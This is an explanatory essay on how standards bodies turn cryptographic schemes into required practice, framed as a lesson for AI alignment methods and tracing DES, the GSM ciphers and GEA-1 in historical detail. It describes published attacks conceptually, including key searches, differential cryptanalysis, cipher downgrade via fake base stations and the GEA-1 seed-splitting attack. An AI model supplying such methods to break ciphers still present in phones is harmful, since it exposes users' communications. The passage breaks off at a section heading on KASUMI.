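# How standards bodies turn cryptographic schemes into required practice, and what alignment methods would need

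## From a published scheme to a guarantee in use

Cryptography uses mathematics to protect information, mainly by keeping it secret, revealing any tampering and establishing who sent it. Phones, bank cards, web browsers and government networks depend on it, and most use methods that outside researchers designed and a standards body wrote down. A standards body publishes agreed technical specifications that are exact enough for companies to build compatible products without contacting each other.

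A cryptographic scheme is a method, such as a cipher, together with a claim about what it protects against. Publishing a scheme does not by itself make anyone's messages safe. That takes several more steps, and much of the history of cryptographic standards since the 1970s concerns who took them and how well. This history may also be relevant to artificial intelligence. Researchers publish alignment methods, which are techniques for making an AI system pursue intended goals or for checking that it does, and these too protect nobody until developers apply them and someone checks the result. Which of the steps did institutions carry out for cryptography, and could similar institutions carry them out for alignment methods?

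### The building blocks

Encryption needs a procedure, called the algorithm, and a key, which is a string of bits that the users keep secret. According to the *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), security should rest on the key alone, because the algorithm's specification may be public.

A block cipher uses a key to turn a block of bits into another block of the same length, and only someone with the key can reverse the process. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 uses 64-bit blocks and a 56-bit key. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses 128-bit blocks and a key of at least 128 bits. Most messages are longer than one block, so a set of rules called the mode of operation specifies how to apply the cipher to a whole message.

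A hash function condenses an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output, called the hash value, without using a key. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash value, or two inputs that produce the same one. A digital signature on a contract is computed from the contract's hash value, so a forger who could write two contracts with the same hash value could move the signature from one to the other.

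Keys come from a random bit generator, a device or algorithm whose output looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its failures are easy to miss because a key from a predictable generator looks like any other key, and the cipher works normally with it. But an attacker who can predict the generator's output can work out the key without attacking the cipher.

Key exchange lets two parties who share no secret create one over a line that others can overhear. In the Diffie–Hellman method, both start from a public number g and a kind of arithmetic in which powers are easy to compute and hard to undo. One party picks a secret x and sends gˣ, and the other picks a secret y and sends gʸ. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both get gˣʸ. An eavesdropper sees gˣ and gʸ, but at the sizes in use, no published method can compute gˣʸ from them in practical time on an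 ordinary computer. Large quantum computers would change that, and NIST's draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) notes that a move to replacements is under way.

Cryptographers call basic components such as block ciphers and hash functions primitives. A protocol combines primitives and specifies which party sends what, in which order and in what format. When a browser opens a secure page, the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol runs a key exchange, checks a signature to establish that the server is the right one, and then encrypts the traffic. A protocol can be insecure even when its primitives are sound. Without the signature check, for example, TLS would still encrypt the traffic, but the browser might be connected to an attacker.

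### Measuring and defining security

A scheme's strength is measured by its security level in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the work the best known attack needs. If no attack is faster than trying every key, an n-bit key gives n bits of security, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, demonstrated a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried more than 88 billion DES keys a second. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours, with some luck, after searching only 24.8% of the possible keys, according to Clayton's record of such contests. Searching all 2⁵⁶ keys would have taken about nine and a half days. At the same speed, searching all 2¹²⁸ keys would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ years, or some nine billion times the age of the universe. A million machines, each a million times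 faster, would still need 120 million years.

Key length sets only an upper limit on the security level, which depends on the best known attack. The hash function MD5 was published in 1992 with a conjectured 64 bits of security against collisions (two inputs with the same hash value). Researchers did not publicly show until 2004 that the true figure was much lower.

The number of bits also leaves open what counts as a break. Cryptographers settle that with a security game, a formal contest between an adversary and a referee called the challenger. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, sets out the usual game for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt:

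1. The challenger generates both keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages.
3. The challenger picks one of the two at random, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the measure of success is the adversary's advantage, |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the key length. "Negligible" means that, as the security parameter grows, the advantage eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in that parameter.

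This test is demanding because the two messages may be just "yes" and "no", and the adversary must still be unable to tell which one was encrypted. A scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails, because the adversary can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext it was given.

Games also make proofs possible. ElGamal encryption hides a message by multiplying it by gˣʸ, the secret from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Shoup considers an altered game in which a random value replaces gˣʸ. The ciphertext then carries no information about the choice of message, so the adversary guesses correctly exactly half the time. An adversary who did noticeably better in the real game could therefore tell gˣʸ from a random value, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible. The proof takes that assumption as given and ties the security of a new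 scheme to an older problem that many people have already tried to solve.

Other primitives have their own games. Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions* gives one for a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The challenger sends the adversary either the generator's output or a truly random string of the same length, and the adversary has to tell which it received.

A proof based on a security game covers only the attacks that the game allows. The adversary in Shoup's game cannot submit altered ciphertexts and observe the response, or time the computer as it decrypts, but an attacker on a real product may be able to do both. In its account of how it develops cryptographic standards, NIST (2016) asks designers for proofs but does not require them, and says reviewers must judge whether a proof assumes an appropriate attacker as well as whether it is correct.

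### The steps between paper and user

The process consists of a precise claim, a full specification, public attempts to break the scheme, selection, a mandate, validation, deployment, and eventually repair or withdrawal. These steps overlap in practice, and the public attempts to break the scheme should never stop.

The security claim comes first because every later step refers to it. NIST looks for a formal statement of what a scheme achieves, based on as few assumptions as possible. Without one, an argument over an attack can go on indefinitely, because the designers can always reply that they never meant the scheme to stop it.

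A full specification then fixes every detail engineers need, down to the order of the bytes and the value of each constant. If it leaves a parameter open, two vendors may choose different values and their products will not be able to communicate, or one may choose a weak value. The specification also needs to explain why each constant was chosen, because a designer could pick constants that create a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it defeat the scheme.

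TETRA, a European radio standard used around the world, shows what can go wrong when a cipher isn't open to public attack. Philips Crypto designed one of its ciphers, TEA1, in 1996 and 1997 for an expert group at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Other members of the group evaluated the cipher, but the design was secret and never went to outside reviewers, according to Crypto Museum. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) gave the first in-depth public analysis of TETRA's security a quarter of a century later. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but in effect reduces it to 32 bits. At the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, this shortens a search through all possible keys from about 435,000 years to a twentieth of a second.

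Experts disagree over whether to call this a backdoor. ETSI has attributed the design to the export rules of the time, and one of the developers has said that the reduction was clearly visible in the code. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* accepts that the weakness is apparent to anyone with the algorithm's description, but objects that an openly 32-bit key would also have satisfied the export rules. The objection seems the stronger point, because most users did not have the description and could see only the stated key length of 80 bits.

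Few people have the skill to break a cryptographic scheme, and publishing one does not ensure that any of them will try. Without a selection process to direct their effort, these experts spread their time thinly over many designs, and buyers have little to rely on but the vendors' own assurances. In a competition, NIST publishes its requirements, accepts designs from researchers anywhere and holds a conference in each round. It narrows the field in stages, explaining each cut, until about five candidates remain. The winners give up their intellectual property claims so that anyone can use the design without royalties. Competitions are slow and expensive, and NIST considers them mainly where experts have not yet agreed on an approach and the candidates need a great deal of new cryptanalysis (the search for attacks). In other cases, it may adopt a standard that another body has already written.

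Selecting a scheme does not put it into use. Adopting it costs money now, but the benefit is not visible until someone attacks, so a vendor under no obligation has a reason to wait. A mandate, which may be a law, a purchasing rule, a contract or a licence condition, removes the option of waiting.

Validation is needed because buyers cannot see what is inside a product, and a faulty implementation may encrypt and decrypt its own messages without any sign of trouble. According to NIST, accredited laboratories therefore test products against its standards, and vendors must correct those that fail. Passing is evidence that a product follows the standard, but not that the standard is good, since even a flawless implementation of TEA1 would have only 32 bits of security.

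Once a scheme is deployed, its security depends on more than the algorithm. NIST compares a key to the combination of a safe, since the strongest safe is useless against a thief who knows the combination. It also warns of poor physical security and badly matched algorithms. Many schemes reach users through another organization's standard, and a correct, approved scheme may go unused if no such standard adopts it. DES became an American national standard in 1981, four years after its publication, and served the financial industry just as electronic transactions were becoming common. AES is the preferred block cipher in the Wi-Fi standard, and every implementation of TLS 1.2 must include it.

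Finally, outdated schemes need to be retired. NIST reviews its main standards at least every five years and can withdraw one immediately or in phases, but computers can keep using a scheme after its standard is withdrawn. Net-NTLMv1, a login protocol for Windows networks that relies on DES, has been a known risk since cryptanalysis in 1999. Losby (2026), in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, reports that consultants at Mandiant, Google's security firm, still find it in live networks, and blames inertia and the lack of a demonstrated immediate risk. To get people to stop using the protocol, Mandiant published tables that let anyone recover the keys in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. Mandiant's decision to make an attack easier suggests that little leverage remains once a scheme is in place.

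### The bodies and their powers

No single body carries out the whole sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its Federal Information Processing Standards bind federal agencies once the Secretary of Commerce approves them, except in national security systems. Companies and foreign governments are not required to follow them, but many do. NIST can run competitions, employ its own cryptographers and withdraw what it has published. The law also requires it to consult other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts those of others. NIST acknowledges that promoting strong cryptography may conflict with the missions of law enforcement and national security agencies, but says it makes its decisions independently.

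The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes voluntary standards for the internet, including TLS. Anyone may take part, and its working groups decide by rough consensus, without counting votes. The chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the serious objections. The IETF has no inspectors and cannot order a browser maker to adopt or drop anything. It has influence because a product that departs from its specifications may fail to connect with everyone else's. A sister research group, the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), advises the IETF on cryptography. The CFRG examines schemes and publishes descriptions that IETF working groups can use, but it does not issue internet standards itself.

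The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of regional telecommunications standards organisations including ETSI, writes the specifications for mobile networks. Network operators and equipment makers do much of the work. A phone that does not follow the specifications cannot join the network, which gives 3GPP more power over manufacturers than the IETF has over software companies. 3GPP has less power over operators, because it cannot compel them to switch on protections that a specification makes optional.

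The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes international standards in many fields, and its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. In cryptography, it often adopts schemes developed elsewhere as international standards. AES, for example, is in a standard that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO cannot require anyone to use its standards, which become compulsory only when a government writes them into law or a customer writes them into a contract.

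## The Data Encryption Standard, 1973 to 2005

### The calls for an algorithm

In the early 1970s the US government wanted to encrypt the unclassified data on its computers, but almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew how. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*). The field had no professional society and only elementary textbooks.

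NBS published an open call for encryption algorithms in May 1973. It asked for a complete specification, a known level of protection, and security that depended only on the key. It also asked the NSA to evaluate the submissions. The NSA's Dickie George, who had worked on the evaluation, recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the call produced only a handful of requests for research grants. The NSA had decided not to submit its own design because it expected few people to trust one.

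A second call in August 1974 brought three submissions. George remembered two as acceptable, one from IBM and one based on the one-time pad. The one-time pad scheme would have been secure, but it needed a new key as long as each message, and distributing so many keys was impractical.

IBM had been working on ciphers since the late 1960s, including one called Lucifer with a 128-bit key. According to *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), IBM had already shown its designs to the NSA, which reviewed them as part of the patent process and suggested that IBM modify one and submit it. On the NSA's advice, IBM shortened the key to 56 bits and changed the cipher's substitution tables, known as S-boxes. IBM made both changes before the submission, so NBS could truthfully say that it published exactly what IBM had sent. NBS published the cipher in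 March 1975 and issued it as a federal standard in January 1977, after almost two years of argument about the two changes.

### What the S-boxes do

DES encrypts a 64-bit block in 16 rounds. Each round computes a 32-bit number from one half of the block and 48 of the 56 key bits. It combines this number with the other half by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The two halves then swap places. XORing the same number twice restores the original, so anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards.

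An S-box, or substitution box, is a fixed table of four rows and 16 columns that replaces six bits with four. The first and last bits of the input select the row, and the middle four select the column. In one of the eight S-boxes in DES, for example, the input 011011 selects row 01 and column 1101, where the entry is 5, or 0101 in binary.

The rest of the cipher is linear, meaning that each output bit is the XOR of certain input bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, DES would be trivial to break, as Don Coppersmith, who was a member of the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The security of DES therefore depends heavily on the numbers in the S-box tables, and the designers did not explain why they chose them.

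### The dispute over 56 bits

In October 1975 Martin Hellman of Stanford University wrote to NBS that he and his colleague Whitfield Diffie thought an intelligence agency might be able to break the proposed standard (Smid and Branstad, 1988, *The Data Encryption Standard*). Hellman imagined a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and put its cost at $20 million. At 10¹² keys a second, it would test all 2⁵⁶ keys (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) in 20 hours.

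The pair published the argument in June 1977 as *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*. They wrote that eight more key bits would multiply the work by 256 and probably put the search beyond even an intelligence agency's budget, while eight fewer would bring it within reach of almost any organization of reasonable size. They also expected the cost to fall to $200,000 within ten years.

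NBS had already responded by holding a workshop in August 1976, where engineers estimated what building a search machine would take. NBS's own DES hardware would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key. A machine that could do it in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990, according to Meissner's *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976). The cost estimate was not very far from Hellman's, and the larger disagreement was over the date. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, thought that $20 million was too low by a factor of ten and that nobody would build such a machine.

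A longer key also raised practical objections. At a second workshop in September 1976, an NBS official reported that a chip only 10 percent more complex would delay Motorola by about two years. Smid and Branstad recall that users and vendors thought a longer key would have cost little, but worried that any change might make their products impossible to export.

The second workshop concluded that a 48-bit key would be too short, that a 56-bit key was adequate for business and that a 64-bit key would have been better. Users who needed more security could encrypt twice with different keys, and NBS would review the standard every five years. Hellman conceded that DES was probably the best standard available at the time, but he estimated that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, it would take only about 12 years for breaking a 56-bit key to become as cheap as breaking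 a 48-bit key was then.

### The unexplained tables

The argument over the S-boxes was harder to settle. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs told the second workshop that the tables looked constructed rather than random. Tuchman agreed, and said that IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger. IBM had learned when it applied for export approval that some of its design principles were already classified. The NSA had asked the company not to reveal those principles or the attacks it had tried during 17 person-years of analysis.

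Critics feared a trapdoor, or backdoor. Lexar, a company that wanted to use DES for large money transfers, had studied the tables and found several patterns it could not explain. One was that changing a single input bit of an S-box always changed at least two output bits. The NSA replied in June 1977 in written comments, which Branstad and colleagues reprint. The NSA confirmed that this pattern was a design criterion but gave no reason for it. It called many of the other patterns interesting but said that no security weakness had been discovered.

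The *Unclassified Summary* (1978) from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES and that IBM had made all the decisions. It also found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Most of the scientists the committee consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

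Suspicion continued after the inquiry. The full study was classified, so outsiders had to take its conclusions on trust. The committee's finding on tampering was also only partly reassuring, because it confirmed that the agency had argued for the shorter key. An agency that reads other people's messages has an interest in a key that it can afford to search for and most others cannot.

### The attack that the S-boxes resisted

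The answer to the S-box question came from outside the government. In the late 1980s, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed a method called differential cryptanalysis, which they published in a series of papers starting in 1990.

An attacker can't follow one message through DES for long, because every round mixes in unknown key bits. Differential cryptanalysis instead tracks the difference between two messages. Suppose the cipher XORs (⊕) bits a from one message and bits b from the other with the same key bits k, then feeds the results into the same S-box. The difference between the two S-box inputs is (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing the key.

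The attacker next predicts the difference that comes out. An S-box has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given input difference. The 16 possible output differences are not equally common among these pairs. For the input difference 110100 in one S-box, eight of the 32 pairs give the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give two. The attacker can chain such likely steps into a path through all the rounds, encrypt many pairs of messages and look for pairs that seem to have followed the path. The attacker can then use those pairs to get information about the key.

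The probability of a path is roughly the product of the probabilities at each S-box, so it shrinks quickly. Coppersmith works through the best path for DES, which involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. All three behave as the attacker needs with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found a way to skip some of the first and last rounds, which leaves 12 rounds and six such events. The chance of all six is 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, which agrees with their estimate that the attack needs 2⁴⁷·² messages chosen by the attacker.

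That is fewer than the 2⁵⁶ trials of a full key search, but the comparison makes the attack look more practical than it is. A key search runs on the attacker's own machines, whereas this attack needs the victim's machine to encrypt every message with the secret key. The fastest DES chips that NBS had validated by 1988 handled 45 million bits a second, so a single chip would have needed more than seven years to encrypt the messages.

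DES held up so well against differential cryptanalysis because its designers had prepared for it. Coppersmith disclosed that the IBM team knew of the attack by 1974 and called it the "T attack", and he published the criteria for the S-boxes. One criterion was that no more than eight of the 32 input pairs with a given nonzero difference may share an output difference. Another was the pattern that had puzzled Lexar, which forces differences to spread to more S-boxes and so makes every differential path less likely. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but the tables had been public since 1975 and anyone could check them against his criteria.

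It is less clear who deserves the credit. Coppersmith describes the criteria as IBM's work, with technical advice from the NSA. George said in 2011 that the NSA "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough. NIST's retrospective, *Data Encryption Standard*, reports that Tuchman changed them to meet a security requirement he had not known about. In all three accounts, the changes made DES stronger.

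Coppersmith said the criteria were kept secret because differential cryptanalysis worked against many ciphers, and publishing them would have revealed the technique to other countries. The secrecy helped the NSA but hurt the public. Sloane proposed filling the suspicious tables at random, which would have removed the protection against differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders also could not improve on criteria they had never seen. Coppersmith later named a criterion that would have helped against linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack by Mitsuru Matsui that exploits S-boxes whose outputs are close to linear. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used it.

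Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to tell a sound assurance from a doubtful one. In its 1977 comments, the NSA vouched for both the S-boxes and the key length. Outsiders could check the claim about the key length by calculating what the chips for a key search would cost, but they couldn't check the claim about the S-boxes until someone rediscovered the attack they were designed to resist. The assurance about the S-boxes proved sound, but the NSA's later role in the Dual_EC_DRBG generator gave people reason to doubt its other assurances.

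### The machine that searched the keys

Officials were still defending DES's key length in the late 1990s. In June 1997 the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the NSA told a House committee that the government could not break such encryption by brute force. By early 1998 volunteers had twice found a DES key by sharing the search among thousands of computers on the internet, first in five months and then in 39 days. A Justice Department official cited the size of such an effort as proof that the FBI could not match it. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, agreed that borrowed computers were no use for real spying, which has to stay private and therefore requires a dedicated machine.

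Engineers had designed several DES-cracking machines on paper. The most detailed design, by Michael Wiener in 1993, would have cost under a million dollars to build and found a key every three hours, but it had little effect on the public debate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) therefore decided to build a machine, which found a key in 56 hours in 1998. It had about 1,500 custom chips. Each chip had 24 search units, and each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of about $210,000, of which $130,000 was for materials. Fewer than ten people, all working part-time, built it in about 18 months.

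Diffie and Hellman's forecast of $200,000 within ten years was too early. EFF's machine was only about a tenth as fast as the one they had described, and by EFF's rule that twice the money buys twice the speed, matching it would have cost more than $2 million in 1998. But they were right that governments would not remain the only ones able to afford the search, and they needed no secret knowledge to predict this.

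### Why DES lasted until 2005

By then DES was very hard to remove, largely because the mandate had worked. Federal agencies that encrypted unclassified data had to use DES. Private firms were free to choose, but EDP Analyzer (1978) observed that they had no good way to judge a cipher's strength. Many relied on the government's endorsement. A common cipher also let equipment from different makers work together. By 1988 NBS had validated 31 implementations, and DES hardware was widely available for under $100. One interbank payment system used DES to protect 560,000 messages a week, worth $1.5 trillion. By December 1997 DES was in 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products.

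Researchers also gained, because they now had a serious cipher and a good reason to attack it. NIST quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier as saying that DES "did more to galvanize the field of cryptanalysis than anything else". George said that DES ended the NSA's monopoly on cryptography. The people who later discovered differential and linear cryptanalysis belonged to this new public field.

The same success made DES hard to replace. A bank could not change its cipher until the banks and cash machines it communicated with could use the new one too. No successor was ready either. The September 1976 workshop had recommended work on one but had not suggested who should do it or pay for it. George recalled that the evaluators had made no provision for a longer key because they never expected DES to last so long.

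In the mid-1980s the NSA planned a replacement that used secret algorithms inside protected chips. Smid and Branstad list the problems with this plan: only approved manufacturers could take part, software versions were impossible, and restrictions on foreign manufacturers would make it hard to encrypt messages between countries. NBS reviewed DES in 1983 and 1988 and kept it both times. Export rules gave companies another reason to stay with weak encryption, since the government generally refused export licences for strong products unless it had a way to recover the keys.

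The easiest fix for DES's short key was to keep the cipher and lengthen the key. Triple DES encrypts each block with one key, decrypts the result with a second and encrypts it again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES, so a new machine can still communicate with an old one. NIST recommended Triple DES in its 1999 revision of the standard, but Triple DES was slow in software, and in 1997 NIST had already begun the competition that produced AES.

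NIST withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after EFF's DES-cracking machine and 28 years after the standard appeared. Diffie predicted in 1998 that no argument about its weakness would outweigh the world's investment in DES equipment, and that people would go on using it for decades. Mandiant was still finding logins in 2026 that used Net-NTLMv1, which relies on DES, and this suggests that he was right.

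## Mobile phone encryption from secret design to 3GPP, 1987 to 2026

DES was a public cipher with secret design criteria. The European committees that planned the first digital mobile network, GSM (the Global System for Mobile Communications, or 2G), in the 1980s kept even the ciphers secret. GSM opened in the early 1990s and eventually served over a billion customers.

### Secret ciphers for GSM

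GSM encrypts only the radio link between a phone and the base station. Barkan, Biham and Keller write in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (2008) that the aim was to make a mobile call about as safe as a landline call, because governments at the time did not want civilians to have strong cryptography.

The engineers first proposed a 128-bit key. *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (The Local, 2014) reports that four of them later told a Norwegian newspaper that British negotiators had opposed it. Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor recalled that Britain wanted 48 bits, while West Germany wanted stronger encryption to keep East Germany from listening in. In Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*, Audestad describes the compromise as a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero. The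 engineers were recalling events from some 25 years earlier, but other evidence supports the detail about the zero bits. *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000) reports that a researcher named Briceno found the same ten zero bits in every deployed version of the main cipher. That left 54 bits, so an attacker had a quarter as many keys to search as with DES.

The main cipher, A5/1, became a standard in 1987. *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security* (Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot, 2015) recounts that export rules restricted A5/1, so a weaker cipher, A5/2, followed in 1989 for markets outside Europe. Manufacturers received the designs under non-disclosure agreements. Handsets carried both ciphers because a phone had to work wherever its owner travelled.

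A5/1 is a stream cipher. It turns the key into a long string of bits, the keystream, and XORs this with the message. Its 64-bit internal state is held in three shift registers of 19, 22 and 23 bits. At each step, the cipher compares one bit from the middle of each register and shifts only the registers whose bit matches the majority. It then XORs the end bits of all three registers to produce the next bit of keystream.

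A rough description of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Briceno worked out both A5/1 and A5/2 in full from an ordinary handset. At the time, A5/1 protected about 130 million customers and A5/2 another 100 million. In the same year, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner announced an attack on A5/2 that took only about 2¹⁶ steps.

A5/1 lasted a few months longer. Biryukov and colleagues exploited its small internal state. An attacker can compute the output of many states in advance and store the results. If the cipher passes through one of those states during a call, the attacker can recognize the state from its output and run the cipher backwards to find the key. A match becomes likely once the number of stored states multiplied by the number of states in the call reaches about 2⁶⁴. Hard disks of the time could hold about 2³⁵ states and a two-minute call supplied about 2²², so the product was too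 small by a factor of roughly 100. But A5/1 restarts every 4.6 milliseconds, which makes some states far more useful to store than others, and the researchers made up the difference by storing those. After a long one-time preparation, a single PC could find a key in about a second from two minutes of keystream.

The attacker still had to know some of the keystream, and therefore some of the conversation. The GSM Association (GSMA), the operators' trade body, still relied on such obstacles ten years later. In late 2009 the researcher Karsten Nohl announced two terabytes of tables for finding A5/1 keys. A GSMA spokeswoman replied that no academic work had yet led to a practical attack on live networks, according to eWEEK's *Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA*. In 2015 Jøsang and colleagues wrote that a high-end PC easily decrypted A5/1 calls.

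### The slow removal of A5/2

In 2003, Barkan and colleagues first presented an attack that required no knowledge of the conversation. GSM adds error-correcting bits to a message before encrypting it, so certain groups of message bits always XOR to zero. If an attacker XORs the same group of encrypted bits, the message cancels out and only keystream remains. A PC could find the key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of an A5/2 call.

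The weakness in A5/2 also endangered customers whose networks never used it. The base station tells the phone which cipher to use, GSM phones cannot check whether a base station is genuine, and the phone uses the same key with every cipher. An attacker with a fake base station could therefore tell the phone to use A5/2, work out the key and use it to read traffic that the real network had encrypted with a stronger cipher. Adding a stronger cipher to the standard did not prevent this attack as long as phones still accepted A5/2.

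The only quick remedy was to remove A5/2 from phones, which the GSMA's security group proposed in *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (May 2004). Meeting reports collected by Osmocom, an open-source mobile network project, show why this was delayed. Some manufacturers were reluctant, and nobody knew how many operators depended on A5/2 alone, because such operators did not attend the standards meetings. 3GPP, which by then maintained the GSM specifications, banned A5/2 from new phones in 2007, eight years after the first attack. The ciphers still shared a key, and *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010) points out that an attacker could use the same method to push a phone from the newer A5/3 down to A5/1.

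### How GEA-1 lost 24 bits

GSM needed another cipher when it gained mobile internet access through GPRS. The Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE), a committee of ETSI, designed GEA-1 in 1998. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it. The cipher had to use a 64-bit key and be generally exportable. SAGE's evaluators concluded that it gave "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping".

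The first public analysis came 23 years later. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and reported in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that GEA-1 gives only 40 bits of security.

GEA-1 scrambles the key and some public data into a 64-bit seed, then uses the seed to fill three registers, A, B and C, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. Each register bit is the XOR of certain seed bits. Each register looks sound on its own, since the seed can put it into any possible state. But A and C can reach only 2⁴⁰ joint states, although their combined 64 bits should allow close to 2⁶⁴.

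The reason is that the seed splits into independent parts of 32, 24 and 8 bits. A and C depend only on the 32-bit and 8-bit parts, and B depends only on the 24-bit and 8-bit parts. This lets an attacker deal with the registers separately:

1. Compute the output of B for all 2³² values of its two parts and store the results in a table.
2. Try all 2⁴⁰ values of the parts that determine A and C.
3. For each, XOR the output of A and C with some known keystream, which shows what B must have produced.
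4. Look that up in the table. A match gives the whole seed, and from the seed the attacker can work back to the key.

The attack needs 65 bits of keystream, which predictable parts of internet packets can supply. Beierle and colleagues recovered the seed in an average of 25 minutes on a cluster of four 64-core processors.

There is strong evidence that GEA-1's strength was limited deliberately, though the export requirement in SAGE's own report includes no figure. Among a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C, none lost more than 9 bits, whereas GEA-1 loses 24. A French decree of 1998 had also lifted some controls on encryption that took no more than 2⁴⁰ trials to break. The successor, GEA-2, came about a year later, after governments had relaxed their rules on encryption. It lacks the hidden structure that weakens GEA-1, but an attacker who knows 1,600 bytes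 of keystream can break it in about 2⁴⁵ operations.

TEA1, the weak TETRA cipher, was likewise designed in secret at ETSI when export rules restricted encryption. After researchers published an analysis of it in 2023, ETSI opened the TETRA ciphers to outside study. In both cases experts had evaluated the cipher in private, and users could not learn from their reports that the stated key length was wrong.

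### How 3GPP makes and enforces a specification

3GPP has written the security specifications for each generation since 3G, which operators launched around 2000. Its security working group, SA3, decides what protection the network needs, asks SAGE for algorithms, reviews the result and sends it to a plenary meeting for approval. SAGE has specified all of 3GPP's own algorithms for 3G, 4G and 5G, according to ETSI's *SAGE Activity Report 2023* (2023). The change history in 3GPP's *Technical provisions* (2002) shows that one specification took only four months to approve. SAGE issued it in May 2002, SA3 accepted it in July and the plenary approved it in September.

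Companies are supposed to build from the versions issued by 3GPP's regional partners, not from 3GPP's own text, according to the front page of a 3GPP specification (2024). The partners reissue 3GPP's documents under their own names and numbers. For example, ETSI reissued 3GPP's report 35.937 as *Specification of the MILENAGE-256 algorithm set* (2026), numbered 135 937.

3GPP also gave up GSM's policy of secrecy. Under its *Use of the algorithm specifications*, 3GPP publishes any algorithm that all phones must share, and accepts that the public may criticise the algorithm while networks are using it. Anyone who builds the algorithm into a product must sign a free licence, which restricts what the algorithm may be used for and forbids them to patent it.

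Phones and base stations everywhere must share the same radio ciphers, but authentication involves secrets that only the SIM card and the customer's own operator hold. 3GPP therefore lets each operator choose its own authentication functions and supplies an example set. Jøsang and colleagues note that this makes repairs much easier, because an operator can replace a weak function by sending out new SIM cards. The radio ciphers are built into the hardware of billions of phones, so an operator cannot replace them. Operators needed the freedom to change authentication functions in GSM, where many had adopted COMP128, a secret example algorithm. Briceno and others reverse-engineered it and found an attack that let criminals clone SIM cards.

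Manufacturers have to include the required ciphers for their phones to connect, but they can leave old ones in, since an extra cipher doesn't stop a phone from connecting. ETSI prohibited GEA-1 in new phones in 2013, yet when Beierle and colleagues tested six models released between 2016 and 2018, all six still supported it. No operator in a survey of 100 still preferred GEA-1, but an attacker could record a session under a stronger cipher, replay the login to the phone from a fake base station and ask for GEA-1. Both sessions would use the same key, so breaking GEA-1 would also expose the recorded session. For almost eight years, the ban depended on manufacturers following the specification. In January 2021, after the researchers reported the problem, the industry's Global Certification Forum added tests to check that phones reject GEA-1.

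Operators have even more latitude. In the same survey, 38 of the 100 preferred to run GPRS with no encryption. GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022) advises operators on which algorithms to use, but its cover describes it as non-binding.

### From MISTY1 to KASUMI

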